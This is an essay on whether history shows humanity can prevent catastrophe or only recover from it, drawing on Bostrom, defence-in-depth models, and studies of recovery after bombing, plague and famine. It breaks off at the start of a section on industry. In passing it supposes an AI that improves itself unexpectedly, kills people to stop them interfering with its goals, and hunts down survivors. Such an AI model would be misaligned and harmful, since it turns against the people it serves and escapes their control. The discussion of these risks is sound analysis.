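# Does history test humanity's ability to recover from catastrophe or its ability to prevent one?

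## The claim that history shows recovery, not prevention

Humanity has survived plagues, famines, world wars and industrial disasters. Some people who are optimistic about artificial intelligence (AI) take this as a reason to expect that humanity will survive AI too. Critics reply that most of this history shows people rebuilding after a harm and learning from it, which they could not do after an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The fear about AI is that systems far more capable than people could cause such a catastrophe.

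A society may be able to recover from a catastrophe but not prevent one, or the reverse. Recovery is the return of population, production, knowledge or institutions after harm. Prevention is action that makes a catastrophe less likely to begin. Rebuilding after every flood proves that a town can recover, but it doesn't show whether the town would have built a levee before the first flood.

### The optimistic argument

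Set out in steps, the argument from history runs as follows:

1. Humanity has faced many grave dangers.
2. It came through each of them.
3. The danger from AI resembles those earlier dangers in whatever respects allowed humanity to come through.
4. So humanity will probably come through AI.

People who argue this way usually leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The second premise is ambiguous, because "came through" can mean that a threatened catastrophe never happened, as in the Cold War, or that one happened and left survivors who could rebuild, as with the Black Death. Two people may therefore accept the premise but mean different things by it.

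Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst who favours light regulation, has made the historical half of the argument several times. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016) quotes his book *Permissionless Innovation*, which says that people have repeatedly found ways to absorb new technologies, however badly these upset their economic, cultural and legal norms. He concludes that "We prevailed and prospered," which is very close to the second premise. Thierer (2020), in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, calls humans "a remarkably resilient species" and attributes this to constant learning through trial and error (the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based a theory of safety on the same mechanism). Both passages concern technology in general, but he has since applied the idea to AI. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts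 call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), a report on a survey of 386 experts, he predicts that the AI revolution will "prove, once again" that people's ability to cope lets them overcome new challenges. His fellow respondents were less sure. About half expected people to be somewhat or very resilient to a much larger role for AI in their lives, and 45% expected little or no resilience.

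Thierer's examples mostly show people recovering from disruption, such as upset customs and laws that no longer fit. These harms are milder than the word "grave" suggests, and the survey too dealt with living alongside AI rather than surviving it. Thierer does not claim that trial and error can cope with everything. In the 2020 chapter he accepts restraint when a technology's harms are, for instance, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, but he puts the burden of proof on those who want to slow it. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) likewise grants that precaution may be necessary for particular uses of AI, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. He objects to precaution as a general rule. If developers must prove a system harmless before they release it, he argues, they lose the chance to learn from experiment,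 and society may lose technologies that would have reduced other dangers, including existential ones. This is a serious point about the drawbacks of prevention, but it does not show that people could recover if prevention failed.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also appeals to resilience. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, writes that "society is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly", and expects that some things will go badly wrong and that people will learn from them. He says this about the second of two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, by which he means a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. In that order, resilience deals with the mistakes that remain after the gravest one has been avoided. Resilience can also be a policy proposal rather than a prediction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do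 AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* treats investment in resilience as a less restrictive alternative to extraordinary controls on AI companies.

The sociologist Steve Fuller goes further than any of them, because he is directly answering fears of human extinction. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he claims that people are not powerful enough to create a weapon that could annihilate all of humanity, and that they are strong enough to recover from whatever "errors of design or judgement" the normal advance of science may bring.

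Fuller wants to revive the thinking of Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the American military. Kahn asked how people would rebuild after a thermonuclear war that had killed between a quarter and a half of the world's population, and he advised developing in advance the technologies that survivors would need the day after. Fuller thinks this was politically easier than trying to prevent such a war, for example by disarming unilaterally. It also proved useful even though no such war happened, since the internet, he says, began as a communication network meant to withstand a nuclear attack. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron had argued that countries that industrialise late can do it faster because they learn from their predecessors, and Fuller supposes that people rebuilding after a catastrophe would have the same advantage over those who came before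 them.

Fuller's second claim depends heavily on his first. Kahn's war leaves at least half the world alive, and only survivors can have the advantage of coming late. Recovery is an answer to existential risk only if no human error can kill everyone or do permanent damage on that scale, a premise Fuller asserts more than he argues for. The Cold War did not test the recovery plans either, because, as Fuller himself says, Doomsday never happened.

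### Bostrom's objection

The objection depends on a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Existential Risks* (2002). He describes the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity together make a grid of six boxes, and he gives an example for each.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
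|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but those it strikes can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal risk either annihilates them or irreversibly cripples them, so that they lose most of their potential to live the kind of life they aspire to. A risk can be endurable and still be intolerable. Bostrom counts both a conventional world war and a decade of worldwide rule by a Nazi-style empire as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

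The same event can belong to different categories depending on whose fate is considered. Bostrom notes that that empire could be terminal for the groups it persecuted, and that genocide did annihilate several Native American nations. This matters for the second premise of the optimistic argument. The claim that "humanity came through" is necessarily made by survivors, and it is true of the species but false of many of the peoples who have belonged to it. History therefore does contain terminal harms, below the global scale.

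Bostrom argues that people learned to manage past hazards by trial and error, which cannot work for existential risks. His examples of past hazards include poisonous foods, earthquakes, the Black Death, two world wars and the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl. Disasters of these types have happened many times, so people could use a reactive approach, in which they see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. With existential risks, Bostrom writes, there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". People instead need foresight and a willingness to pay for preventive action against something nobody has ever seen. He doubts that institutions and instincts formed by other risks will reliably provide either. Markets also tend to provide too little protection against extinction, because it benefits everyone whether or not they contribute to it.

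Bostrom's account also weakens the first premise. He thinks that, apart from the impact of a very large asteroid or comet, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. If he is right, nearly all the grave dangers in the first premise were endurable, and humanity has survived few existential dangers, and those were recent. The first man-made risk he lists is the first atomic bomb test, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to act on what they know at the time. However, surviving an impossible disaster is poor evidence of skill at avoiding disasters. The nuclear arsenals of the Cold War, which he lists next, are a much better test.

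Almost by definition, nobody can learn from their own extinction, but that doesn't rule out learning about extinction from something else, such as a smaller accident with the same cause.

### Three layers of defence

The distinction between prevention and recovery leaves out a stage in between. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three phases, with a layer of defence at each. Prevention reduces the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response reduces the chance that it grows into a global one. Resilience reduces the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

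Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "resilience" more narrowly than most people do. The word commonly means the capacity of any system or community to withstand harm and recover from it, which is roughly how the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction defines it. They usually reserve it for the ability of humanity as a whole to recover from a global catastrophe well enough to survive in the long term. They use "response" more broadly than the UN office does, to cover emergency services and any other step that may stop a catastrophe from becoming global, even one that people take beforehand.

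To cause extinction, a danger must get past all three layers. For a given risk and a given period, say until 2100, the probability of extinction is therefore a product:

p = c × g × e

Here p is the probability that this risk causes human extinction within the period, and c is the probability that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. The probability that the catastrophe, once begun, becomes global is g, and the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction is e. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves p. The effect of an absolute cut in one factor depends on the other two. For example, lowering c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 × g × e, which is substantial if the later layers are weak but close to zero if they are strong.

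In these terms, the argument from recovery is that e, or g and e together, is so low that p stays small even when c is large, because people are so good at containing damage and rebuilding afterwards. That may well be correct for plague or conventional war. But each factor is specific to a particular risk, so a low e for plague implies a low e for AI only if we add the unstated third premise. Where g and e are both close to 1, p is almost equal to c, and keeping p low depends almost entirely on prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include AI as a more speculative example, in which a system improves itself faster than anyone foresaw, then kills people so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. They suggest that such an adversary may get through the resilience layer more easily than a disease would, since it can anticipate the survivors' plans.

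With a large enough budget, they would usually spend on all three layers, not only on prevention, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. They also think prevention is common. People tend to avoid and discourage whatever harms them, so most damaging activities never grow large. Extinction risks are the exceptions that escape this caution, for instance because the cause is natural or nobody yet knows about the harm.

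### First-time prevention

Asbestos was already in widespread use when people realised that it damaged health, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recount. Governments that later restricted it prevented a great deal of disease, but only after asbestos had already harmed people. This is repeat prevention, which stops further instances of a harm after at least one has occurred. First-time prevention stops a kind of harm before it has ever happened. If the first harm from asbestos had been the death of everyone on Earth, no government would have been left to restrict it. Preventing extinction therefore requires first-time prevention.

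How hard it is to prevent a harm the first time depends on what counts as the same kind of harm. A pandemic that killed everyone would be the first human extinction, but it would follow many earlier pandemics. Quarantine and vaccines, which people developed against earlier diseases, might help to stop it. Learning to prevent repeats of small harms can therefore help people prevent a large one the first time, provided that the small harms resemble the large one closely enough. That resemblance is harder to judge with a new technology.

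An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. The product formula covers only extinction, leaving out other permanent losses by design. Bostrom's definition is wider, and only the first of his four classes of existential disaster, "bangs", consists of sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into what he calls posthumanity, a far more advanced successor. In a "shriek", humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but one that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. A "whimper" is a gradual and irrevocable drift away from the things people value. Readers who care little for posthumanity will define these classes differently, but they can still accept that a catastrophe can be terminal without killing everyone. Bostrom counts a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for an individual, even though the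 prisoner is still alive.

Recovery requires survivors, but their survival does not guarantee it. After a collapse of civilisation, people might never regain what they had lost, and then die out in a later disaster that an advanced society would easily have avoided. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the likelihood of such a permanent loss as an open question. If the loss were permanent, the survivors could not reverse it even if they understood what had gone wrong.

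The argument therefore depends on several questions of fact and one or two of inference. What did societies use to recover from war, plague and famine, and would any of it remain after a catastrophe that struck everywhere at once? How much harm do people need to suffer before they correct its causes, and can a near miss be enough? Has anyone ever prevented a new kind of disaster before it first happened, and if so, what did they have to know beforehand? Does a long run of recoverable disasters give any evidence about an unrecoverable one? Could people undo the harm that an advanced AI system might cause? If not, would smaller failures come first, and would they be similar enough for people to learn how to prevent the irreversible harm?

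## How societies recovered from war, plague and famine

Societies recover using what the catastrophe left behind. Bombing destroys buildings and machines, but most residents usually survive and still know how to make things. Plague kills people but leaves houses, tools and fields. Famine kills some people and drives others away. Survivors first need food and shelter, which often come from places that escaped the catastrophe. Then people who fled return or newcomers replace them, while savings, loans or grants pay for rebuilding. Population losses take longest to reverse, because only births and migration can make up for the deaths.

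### Why ruined economies tend to catch up

Economists usually explain rapid rebuilding with the neoclassical growth model, which Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, apply to the districts of a country after a war. A district's output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here K is the district's capital, such as buildings, machines and roads, and L is its labour force. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters relative to labour. A covers everything else that makes capital and labour productive, including technology and institutions.

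A common textbook value for α, capital's share of income, is one third. At that value, bombing that destroys half the capital cuts output by about 21%, but an extra machine then adds about 59% more output than it would have before the war. Investment in the ruined district therefore pays well, and capital flows in until the advantage is gone. A plague that kills 40% of the workers and spares the capital cuts total output by about 29% but raises output per surviving worker by about 19%. In both cases output per person tends to return to its old path, as long as productivity, A, has not changed.

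Recovery can fail if people become too poor to save and so cannot replace what they lost, which economists call a poverty trap. Miguel and Roland show that a government can generally keep a whole country out of one by moving capital into its poorest districts one after another. The country or its foreign donors must have enough capital left to lift at least one district out first, so a ruined district depends on a government and wealth that survived elsewhere.

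### After bombing

The American bombing of Japan in the Second World War is the best-known test of how cities recover. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) followed 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. The bombing hit 66 cities, destroying almost half of their buildings and killing about 300,000 people. Some cities lost as much as half their population to death, disappearance or flight.

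Davis and Weinstein estimated how much of a city's wartime loss persisted years later. They compared the growth of each city's share of the total population after the war with its growth during the war. If ρ is the fraction of a wartime loss that persists, the coefficient linking the two growth rates should equal ρ − 1. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the loss was permanent, and −1 that the city had fully recovered. Since wartime growth also reflected things other than bombing, they used only the part that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict.

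The coefficient for growth between 1947 and 1960 was −1.048, which implies that the typical city had fully regained its relative size within 15 years. When Davis and Weinstein allowed for the cities' growth before the war, the recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965. They later found, in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), that a bombed city typically regained even the industries it had before.

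These results are impressive, but two features of the war made recovery easier. About 80% of the cities, holding 37% of the urban population, were almost undamaged. In the 144 cities that suffered casualties, deaths averaged only about 1% of residents. Most of the missing people had fled because they had nowhere to live, and they could return.

Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder cases, because the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% of Hiroshima's residents and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. Returning refugees could not have made up such losses, yet both cities went back to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima a little more slowly than other cities. Money earmarked for reconstruction explains little of this. Davis and Weinstein estimate that it added less than one percentage point to the growth of the worst-hit cities between 1947 and 1960, when those cities grew by 55 to 96%. However, they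 did not count food aid, income support and industrial subsidies available nationwide.

The method would also have detected no harm if the war had shrunk every Japanese city by the same proportion, because no city's share would have changed. The results therefore describe how some cities recovered relative to others, in a country that was itself growing again.

Newer work on Hiroshima confirms the recovery but disputes the reason for it. Davis and Weinstein credit advantages of location that bombs cannot remove, such as a river, coast or plain. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, which uses data on individual city blocks, reports that the destroyed centre was the main hub of economic activity again within five years, and that its observed natural advantages do not explain this. Yamagishi (2023) attributes the rebuilding to the benefits people and firms get from being near each other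 (agglomeration) and to the expectation that the centre would recover. If that is right, people rebuilt central Hiroshima partly because they expected others to do so, and a more pessimistic population might have built elsewhere.

Vietnam was far poorer than Japan and mostly rural, so a poverty trap was more likely there. Miguel and Roland used American military records of the bombs, missiles and rockets dropped on 584 districts. About 70% of the ordnance fell on 10% of the districts. In Quang Tri, the worst-hit province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

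Simply comparing bombed and unbombed districts could mislead, since commanders may have picked targets that were already poorer or richer. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, where the great powers had drawn the border between North and South Vietnam in 1954. The heaviest fighting took place near this line, but the line's exact position had little to do with local prospects.

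By this method, going from no bombing to the average amount raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. The average poverty rate was 41%, so any lasting effect was small. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* also found no robust long-term harm to consumption, literacy or population density. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew faster. The paper's later corrigendum reports that the original analysis placed districts about two degrees of latitude too far north, but that the estimates changed only modestly.

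Much of the recovery can be explained by the survival of people and land and by state spending on rebuilding. Many bombs fell on forest and farmland, which can regrow. People sheltered in tunnels or fled for a time, and up to half a million workers in the North repaired roads, bridges and other infrastructure. After the war, the provinces that had suffered most received more government money, with on average 31% more state investment per head than the others between 1981 and 1985.

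More heavily bombed districts even had better access to electricity by 1999. This slightly supports Fuller's idea that people who rebuild can overtake those who never had to. In this case, though, a surviving state chose where to build, possibly to reward regions that had resisted the Americans.

Miguel and Roland could not measure the war's effect on Vietnam as a whole. If less damaged regions paid for the others' recovery, the gap between them would close even though everyone was worse off. They note that income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia, but they call the comparison speculative because the countries differ in many other ways.

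The claim that bombed districts fully recovered is now disputed. Le Thy Ha's *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts* (2026) compares villages in the South rather than districts across the country. The American military had given each village a security score and rounded it. Villages just below a rounding threshold were bombed much more heavily in the next quarter than almost identical villages just above it, so which villages were bombed depended a good deal on chance.

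By 2018 the bombed villages had regained their populations, and Le Thy Ha found no lasting effect on education. But an average level of bombing raised the share of people in low-skilled work by about 10 percentage points, even among those born after the war, and lowered incomes by more than 50%. Only the youngest group, born between 1994 and 2003, seems to have escaped the effect on occupations.

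An income loss of that size is hard to believe, and Le Thy Ha is cautious about it. When the analysis combines all ages, the loss is about 38%, and Le Thy Ha suggests that small samples may have inflated the separate estimates for old and young. Farm income is also difficult to measure. Using Miguel and Roland's district data, Le Thy Ha again finds lower incomes, but the estimate implies a loss of only about 9% at the average level of bombing. The evidence that some harm lasted is therefore stronger than the evidence of its size. District averages can also hide villages that never caught up.

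The wars economists study may also be a biased sample. Miguel and Roland note that countries that recover are more likely to collect the statistics this research needs, while a country whose institutions have collapsed, such as Somalia, may have no data for measuring lasting harm. They also warn that Vietnam had a strong central government and a sense of national unity, which civil wars often destroy. Laos, which American aircraft bombed during the same conflict, seems to have done worse. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) links the war's legacy to slower economic growth in Laos, which remains one of the world's poorest countries.

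### After plague

The Black Death killed about 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352 but, unlike bombing, left buildings and equipment intact. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) covers 165 cities that held 60% of Western Europe's urban population in 1300. On average, these cities took up to two centuries to regain their earlier size.

To measure the effect of the plague itself, Jedwab and colleagues needed each city's death rate to be largely a matter of luck, and they argue that it was. The disease entered Europe through Messina in Sicily, only the continent's 55th largest city, and became less deadly as it spread. Cities that caught it three years after Messina had death rates 39 percentage points lower than those that caught it within a month. The death rates are approximate. For some places no figure survives, so Jedwab and colleagues had to convert a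 chronicler's words into a number, counting "high" mortality as 50% and "decimated" as 80%.

The average also hides large differences between cities. Cities on coasts and rivers grew fastest after the plague, as did those in trading networks such as the Hanseatic League, an association of northern European cities. The published study, *Pandemics and cities*, attributes this pattern to people moving disproportionately to places with better immovable resources, such as good farmland. Well-placed cities could thus draw people from badly placed ones. Jedwab and colleagues think many of today's prominent cities might have remained marginal without these advantages.

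A city also recovered more slowly when the death rate was high across its region than when it was high only in that city. The paper suggests that cities affected their neighbours, though its estimate of this effect is imprecise.

### Downturns in prehistory

Archaeology extends the record much further back, but in less detail. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examined 16 regions over 30,000 years. The study used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as an index of population size, and defined a downturn as a period when the index fell significantly below the expected growth. It found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. In about a third of them, the index fell by more than half.

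Riris and colleagues distinguish resistance from resilience. Resistance is higher when the index falls less. Resilience here means only how much of the fall a population had recovered by the end of the downturn, with a score of 1 for full recovery and 0 for none. The median resilience score was 0.64, which implies that a population still below its starting level had regained about 78% of what it had lost.

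That recovery is good but incomplete. A downturn ended when growth was no longer clearly below expectation, and in 86% of downturns the index was still below its starting level at that point. Another downturn often began before the population had fully recovered.

Their main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered from them more fully. They speculate that people passed on what they had learned, for example about how to use the land. This would support the idea that societies learn by trial and error, but part of the result may come from how they measured frequency. They divided the number of downturns a region had experienced so far by the length of the current one. A shorter downturn therefore gets a higher frequency, and it may also be shallower because the population had less time to fall.

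Riris and colleagues also left out studies that reported no downturns. A count of dated remains cannot distinguish the original inhabitants' descendants from newcomers who settled on their land, so if one people died out and another replaced it, the index would show a recovery.

### Losses that lasted

Cyclones do less damage than war, but their effect on income can last for decades. *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, by the economists Solomon Hsiang and Amir Jina (2014), reconstructs every country's exposure to tropical cyclones from 1950 to 2008 and compares the country's growth before and after each strike. Twenty years after a cyclone at the 90th percentile of severity, income per person was 7.4% lower than the earlier trend implied. Growth had slowed only slightly in any one year, so the loss was easy to miss. Rich and poor countries both lost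 income, but countries with more experience of cyclones lost less, which fits the finding about frequent downturns.

This is consistent with the results from Japan, because Davis and Weinstein compared cities with one another, whereas Hsiang and Jina compared each country's growth with what it would have been without the disaster. So a country can rebuild all its houses and still never make up the growth it lost.

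Ireland's population has not returned to its level before the famine of the 1840s. The island had about 8.2 million people at the 1841 census. Potato blight arrived in 1845, and by 1851 roughly a million people had died of hunger and disease and at least as many had emigrated, leaving a population of about 6.6 million. It kept falling long after the famine ended, to about 4.4 million in 1911. At the censuses of 2021 and 2022 it was just over 7 million, more than a million below the 1841 figure.

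Undamaged neighbours can help people survive a catastrophe without restoring the place they came from, as happened in Ireland after the Great Famine of the 1840s. Ireland belonged to the United Kingdom, one of the richest states of the time, but the government's relief was badly inadequate. People who left could find work in Britain and North America, and emigration reduced Ireland's population for decades. Many emigrants lived better than they could have at home, and wages rose for those who stayed.

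The Indigenous peoples of the Americas suffered a far larger loss. Riris and colleagues mention their depopulation as an example of a decline that lasted for centuries. Koch, Brierley, Maslin and Lewis (2019), whom they cite, estimate that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and that the Indigenous population had fallen by about 90% by 1600. European colonists brought smallpox, measles and other diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. They also waged war, enslaved people and seized land.

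After the Black Death, Europe's survivors kept their land, governments and trading partners, and many could demand higher wages. In the Americas, new epidemics and settlers arrived from outside before the survivors of earlier epidemics could recover, and the settlers took much of the land and labour that recovery would have required. Some Indigenous peoples survived and have grown again, but others lost their languages and political independence or disappeared altogether.

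### A place can recover without its people

Most studies of recovery measure how many people live in a place, not whether those people or their ancestors suffered the harm. The Americas are an extreme example. They now have about a billion inhabitants, many times more than in 1492, so by population alone they would count as one of history's great recoveries.

Some cities took two centuries to regain their population after the Black Death, so nobody who survived the plague lived to see them recover. Hiroshima returned to its old growth trend, but tens of thousands of people had died there, and Davis and Weinstein mention that other Japanese people discriminated against the survivors. Miguel and Roland found some evidence that disability was still more common in the heavily bombed provinces of Vietnam in 2002.

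Migration can also make a place look better or worse off than its original residents are. According to Le Thy Ha, the war displaced about 10 million people in South Vietnam, almost half its population, between 1965 and 1974. After the war the government sent millions of city dwellers to the countryside, including many who were poor or unemployed. The low incomes in bombed villages in 2018 may therefore partly reflect who moved there, and some families from those villages may have prospered elsewhere.

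The effects of bombing can persist in families and neighbourhoods after a city recovers. In Germany, where bombed cities also largely regained their populations, the economists Halbmeier and Schröder found that people whose fathers came from heavily bombed areas had about 17% less wealth, according to Le Thy Ha. Part of that gap may be houses and land that their parents lost and could not pass on. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes modest social and economic disadvantages in some Tokyo neighbourhoods that were still visible decades after the firebombing, although the city as a whole had recovered and become rich.

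The right measure of recovery depends on the question. For justice or welfare, the fate of the victims matters most. For human extinction, the relevant population is humanity as a whole. The repopulation of ruined places is not enough to show that humanity could recover, because a city can replace its dead with people from elsewhere, which humanity as a whole cannot do.

### What the recoveries depended on

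The successful recoveries had several conditions in common, although no case tests each of them separately.

| Condition | Where it helped | What a worldwide catastrophe could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with the necessary skills | Most residents of bombed Japanese cities lived | Extinction removes it; very high death tolls could leave too few skilled people |
| An undamaged outside world | Most Japanese cities escaped bombing; less damaged Vietnamese provinces could spare resources | Removes it by definition, if the damage is severe everywhere |
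| Usable land, buildings or equipment | Medieval cities kept their buildings; Vietnamese farmland regrew | A disease would spare most of it; a war or a lasting change of climate might not |
| A government that can direct resources | Vietnam invested more in heavily bombed provinces | Could destroy many governments at once |
| An end to the harm | The bombing of Japan stopped in 1945 | A continuing harm could strike survivors again, as in the Americas |
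| Confidence that others will rebuild | Hiroshima's centre, on Yamagishi's account | Could weaken it everywhere |

Undamaged regions outside the stricken society matter most for the argument from history, because nearly all the evidence comes from societies that had them. These regions supplied migrants, capital, trade and a place of refuge. But their presence does not guarantee recovery, because outsiders can fail to help, as in Ireland, or cause the harm themselves, as in the Americas.

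Some evidence suggests that recovery slows as the undamaged area shrinks. Damaged Japanese cities regained their relative size in 15 to 20 years, when most of the country's cities were unharmed. European cities took up to two centuries after a plague that struck almost the whole continent, and they took longer where the surrounding region had also suffered badly. The comparison is rough because Japan lost mainly buildings and had a modern economy, while medieval Europe lost people and faced further outbreaks. Even in Europe, some cities and regions escaped the first outbreak lightly, so neither case shows how places recover when everywhere is badly damaged.

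Without migrants, births alone would have to replace the dead. A population that has lost 40% must grow by two thirds to regain its old size, which takes two centuries at about 0.26% a year. At the same rate, a population that had lost 90% would need about nine centuries, and it would have to avoid another disaster for most of that time.

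## Whether recovery would work after a worldwide catastrophe

Survivors of past disasters could usually turn to places the disaster had missed. After a worldwide catastrophe, people would have to rebuild from whatever they had left. They might or might not regain a population large enough to last, farming that can feed it, industry, and tolerable institutions. People could regain some of these without the others, so humanity might survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe.

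The researcher Luisa Rodriguez's 2020 analysis is the most detailed argument that people would survive a collapse. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, since no university has a department for it and governments have little incentive to plan for a world where their own countries probably no longer exist. The philosopher William MacAskill advised her, and he also argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover.

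Rodriguez defines civilisational collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power, transport and government, stopping at the same time for more than six months. She imagines three catastrophes and asks whether a collapse after each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
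|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and severe cooling | Fairly unlikely |

She calls the work a first step, and she records how long she spent on each part, often only one to three hours.

### A surviving population

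To repopulate the Earth, a group of survivors must be large enough to maintain its genetic diversity and have a reasonable balance of the sexes. Rodriguez puts the minimum size at 100 to 1,000 people. A smaller group might survive, but it would have more inherited disease. Even a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, 800 times the upper figure, so extinction would require nearly every group of survivors to fail.

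If there are N groups, each with a probability q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is

P = q^N

Suppose that 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance of human extinction is only about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 10,000, each with the same 99% chance of dying out, the risk of extinction rises to 45%. Rodriguez thinks 90% is the highest reasonable figure for a group of that size, which lowers the risk to about 1 in 5,000. For eight groups of 100,000, her highest figure is 80%, which gives a risk of about 17%.

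Rodriguez acknowledges that these results depend on independence. She argues that scattered groups would face different weather, diseases and neighbours, and that hardly any catastrophe would damage every region equally. But suppose there is also a probability r that a single cause kills every group, for example a disease that reaches everyone or an AI system that hunts survivors down. The formula then becomes

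P = r + (1 − r) × q^N

If r is 5%, the risk of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. We can learn a good deal about q from local disasters, but very little about r.

Survivors might also be too thinly spread. If the 800,000 lived in bands of ten, each band would be too small to last unless it found others. Rodriguez calculates that a band would typically need to cross an area about the size of the English county of Oxfordshire to meet another. She leaves out mountains and oceans and assumes that people want to meet, although survivors of a plague might well avoid strangers. She doubts that thousands of groups would keep finding one another for a generation.

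Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. If so, humanity could survive almost any catastrophe that left a few hundred thousand people alive in different places.

### Farming

At first, survivors would live on what remained in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez calls this the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book on rebuilding civilisation, *The Knowledge*. The supplies would feed billions of people for only several months to a year, so she expects violence and mass starvation until far fewer people remain. A smaller population might live on them for a year to a decade, if people ate the food before it spoiled.

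During that time, many survivors would have to learn to feed themselves. Rodriguez considers the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's accounts of several European expeditions whose members starved in places where local people lived well. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the Inuit did. She answers that one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and that the others would have books, knives, matches and plastic bottles. She searched a popular survival handbook and found almost all the information that Henrich's explorers had lacked. But reading about a technique is much easier than mastering it, and a family might starve if its first harvest failed.

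Farming also determines how many people can survive. Rodriguez cites estimates that the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers with very primitive tools, but up to three billion people using advanced traditional farming and eating mostly plants.

Readers who commented on her analysis disagreed about whether it was too pessimistic or too optimistic. One argued that a pandemic that killed half of humanity would not cause a collapse, because the survivors could run the best half of the farms and power plants and would have twice as much stored food each. Another replied that workers would be too frightened to turn up, and that modern crop varieties might yield less than traditional ones without artificial fertiliser and pesticides.

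Nuclear winter is a harder test, because it could damage harvests almost everywhere at once. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) contrasts the findings of two modelling teams. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimate that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues (2019) expect less soot and a milder outcome.

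Xia and colleagues used a climate model to calculate how a given amount of soot would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight. They put those changes into crop and fishery models to predict harvests and catches. They then worked out how many calories each country would have in the second year, assuming people had eaten all the stored food and international food trade had stopped.

The worst of their six scenarios puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The world's cropland cools by as much as 14.8°C, and the main crops provide about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. By the end of the second year, about 5.3 billion of the world's 6.7 billion people (the 2010 population) have no food.

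This is terrible, but it leaves more than a billion people with enough to eat, so it doesn't contradict Rodriguez's claim that humanity would survive. It does make outside help much less likely. Australia would have more food per person than other countries, because the cooling would do little harm to its wheat, and New Zealand would also do relatively well. Both would probably receive many refugees, and they could not feed billions of people abroad.

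The model may be too pessimistic because it leaves out cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses and unusual foods such as seaweed, or too optimistic because it also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser. Other models, which assume continued trade and rapid adaptation, suggest that people could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths, but that would take a great deal of cooperation between frightened governments. In early 2026 researchers still disagreed about how much soot would come from burning cities, and the first trials of how crops grow in such dim light were unfinished.

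### Industry

People can live by traditional farming for thousands of years, as they have before, but industry needs fuel, metal, technical knowledge and enough spare food for some people to stop farming.

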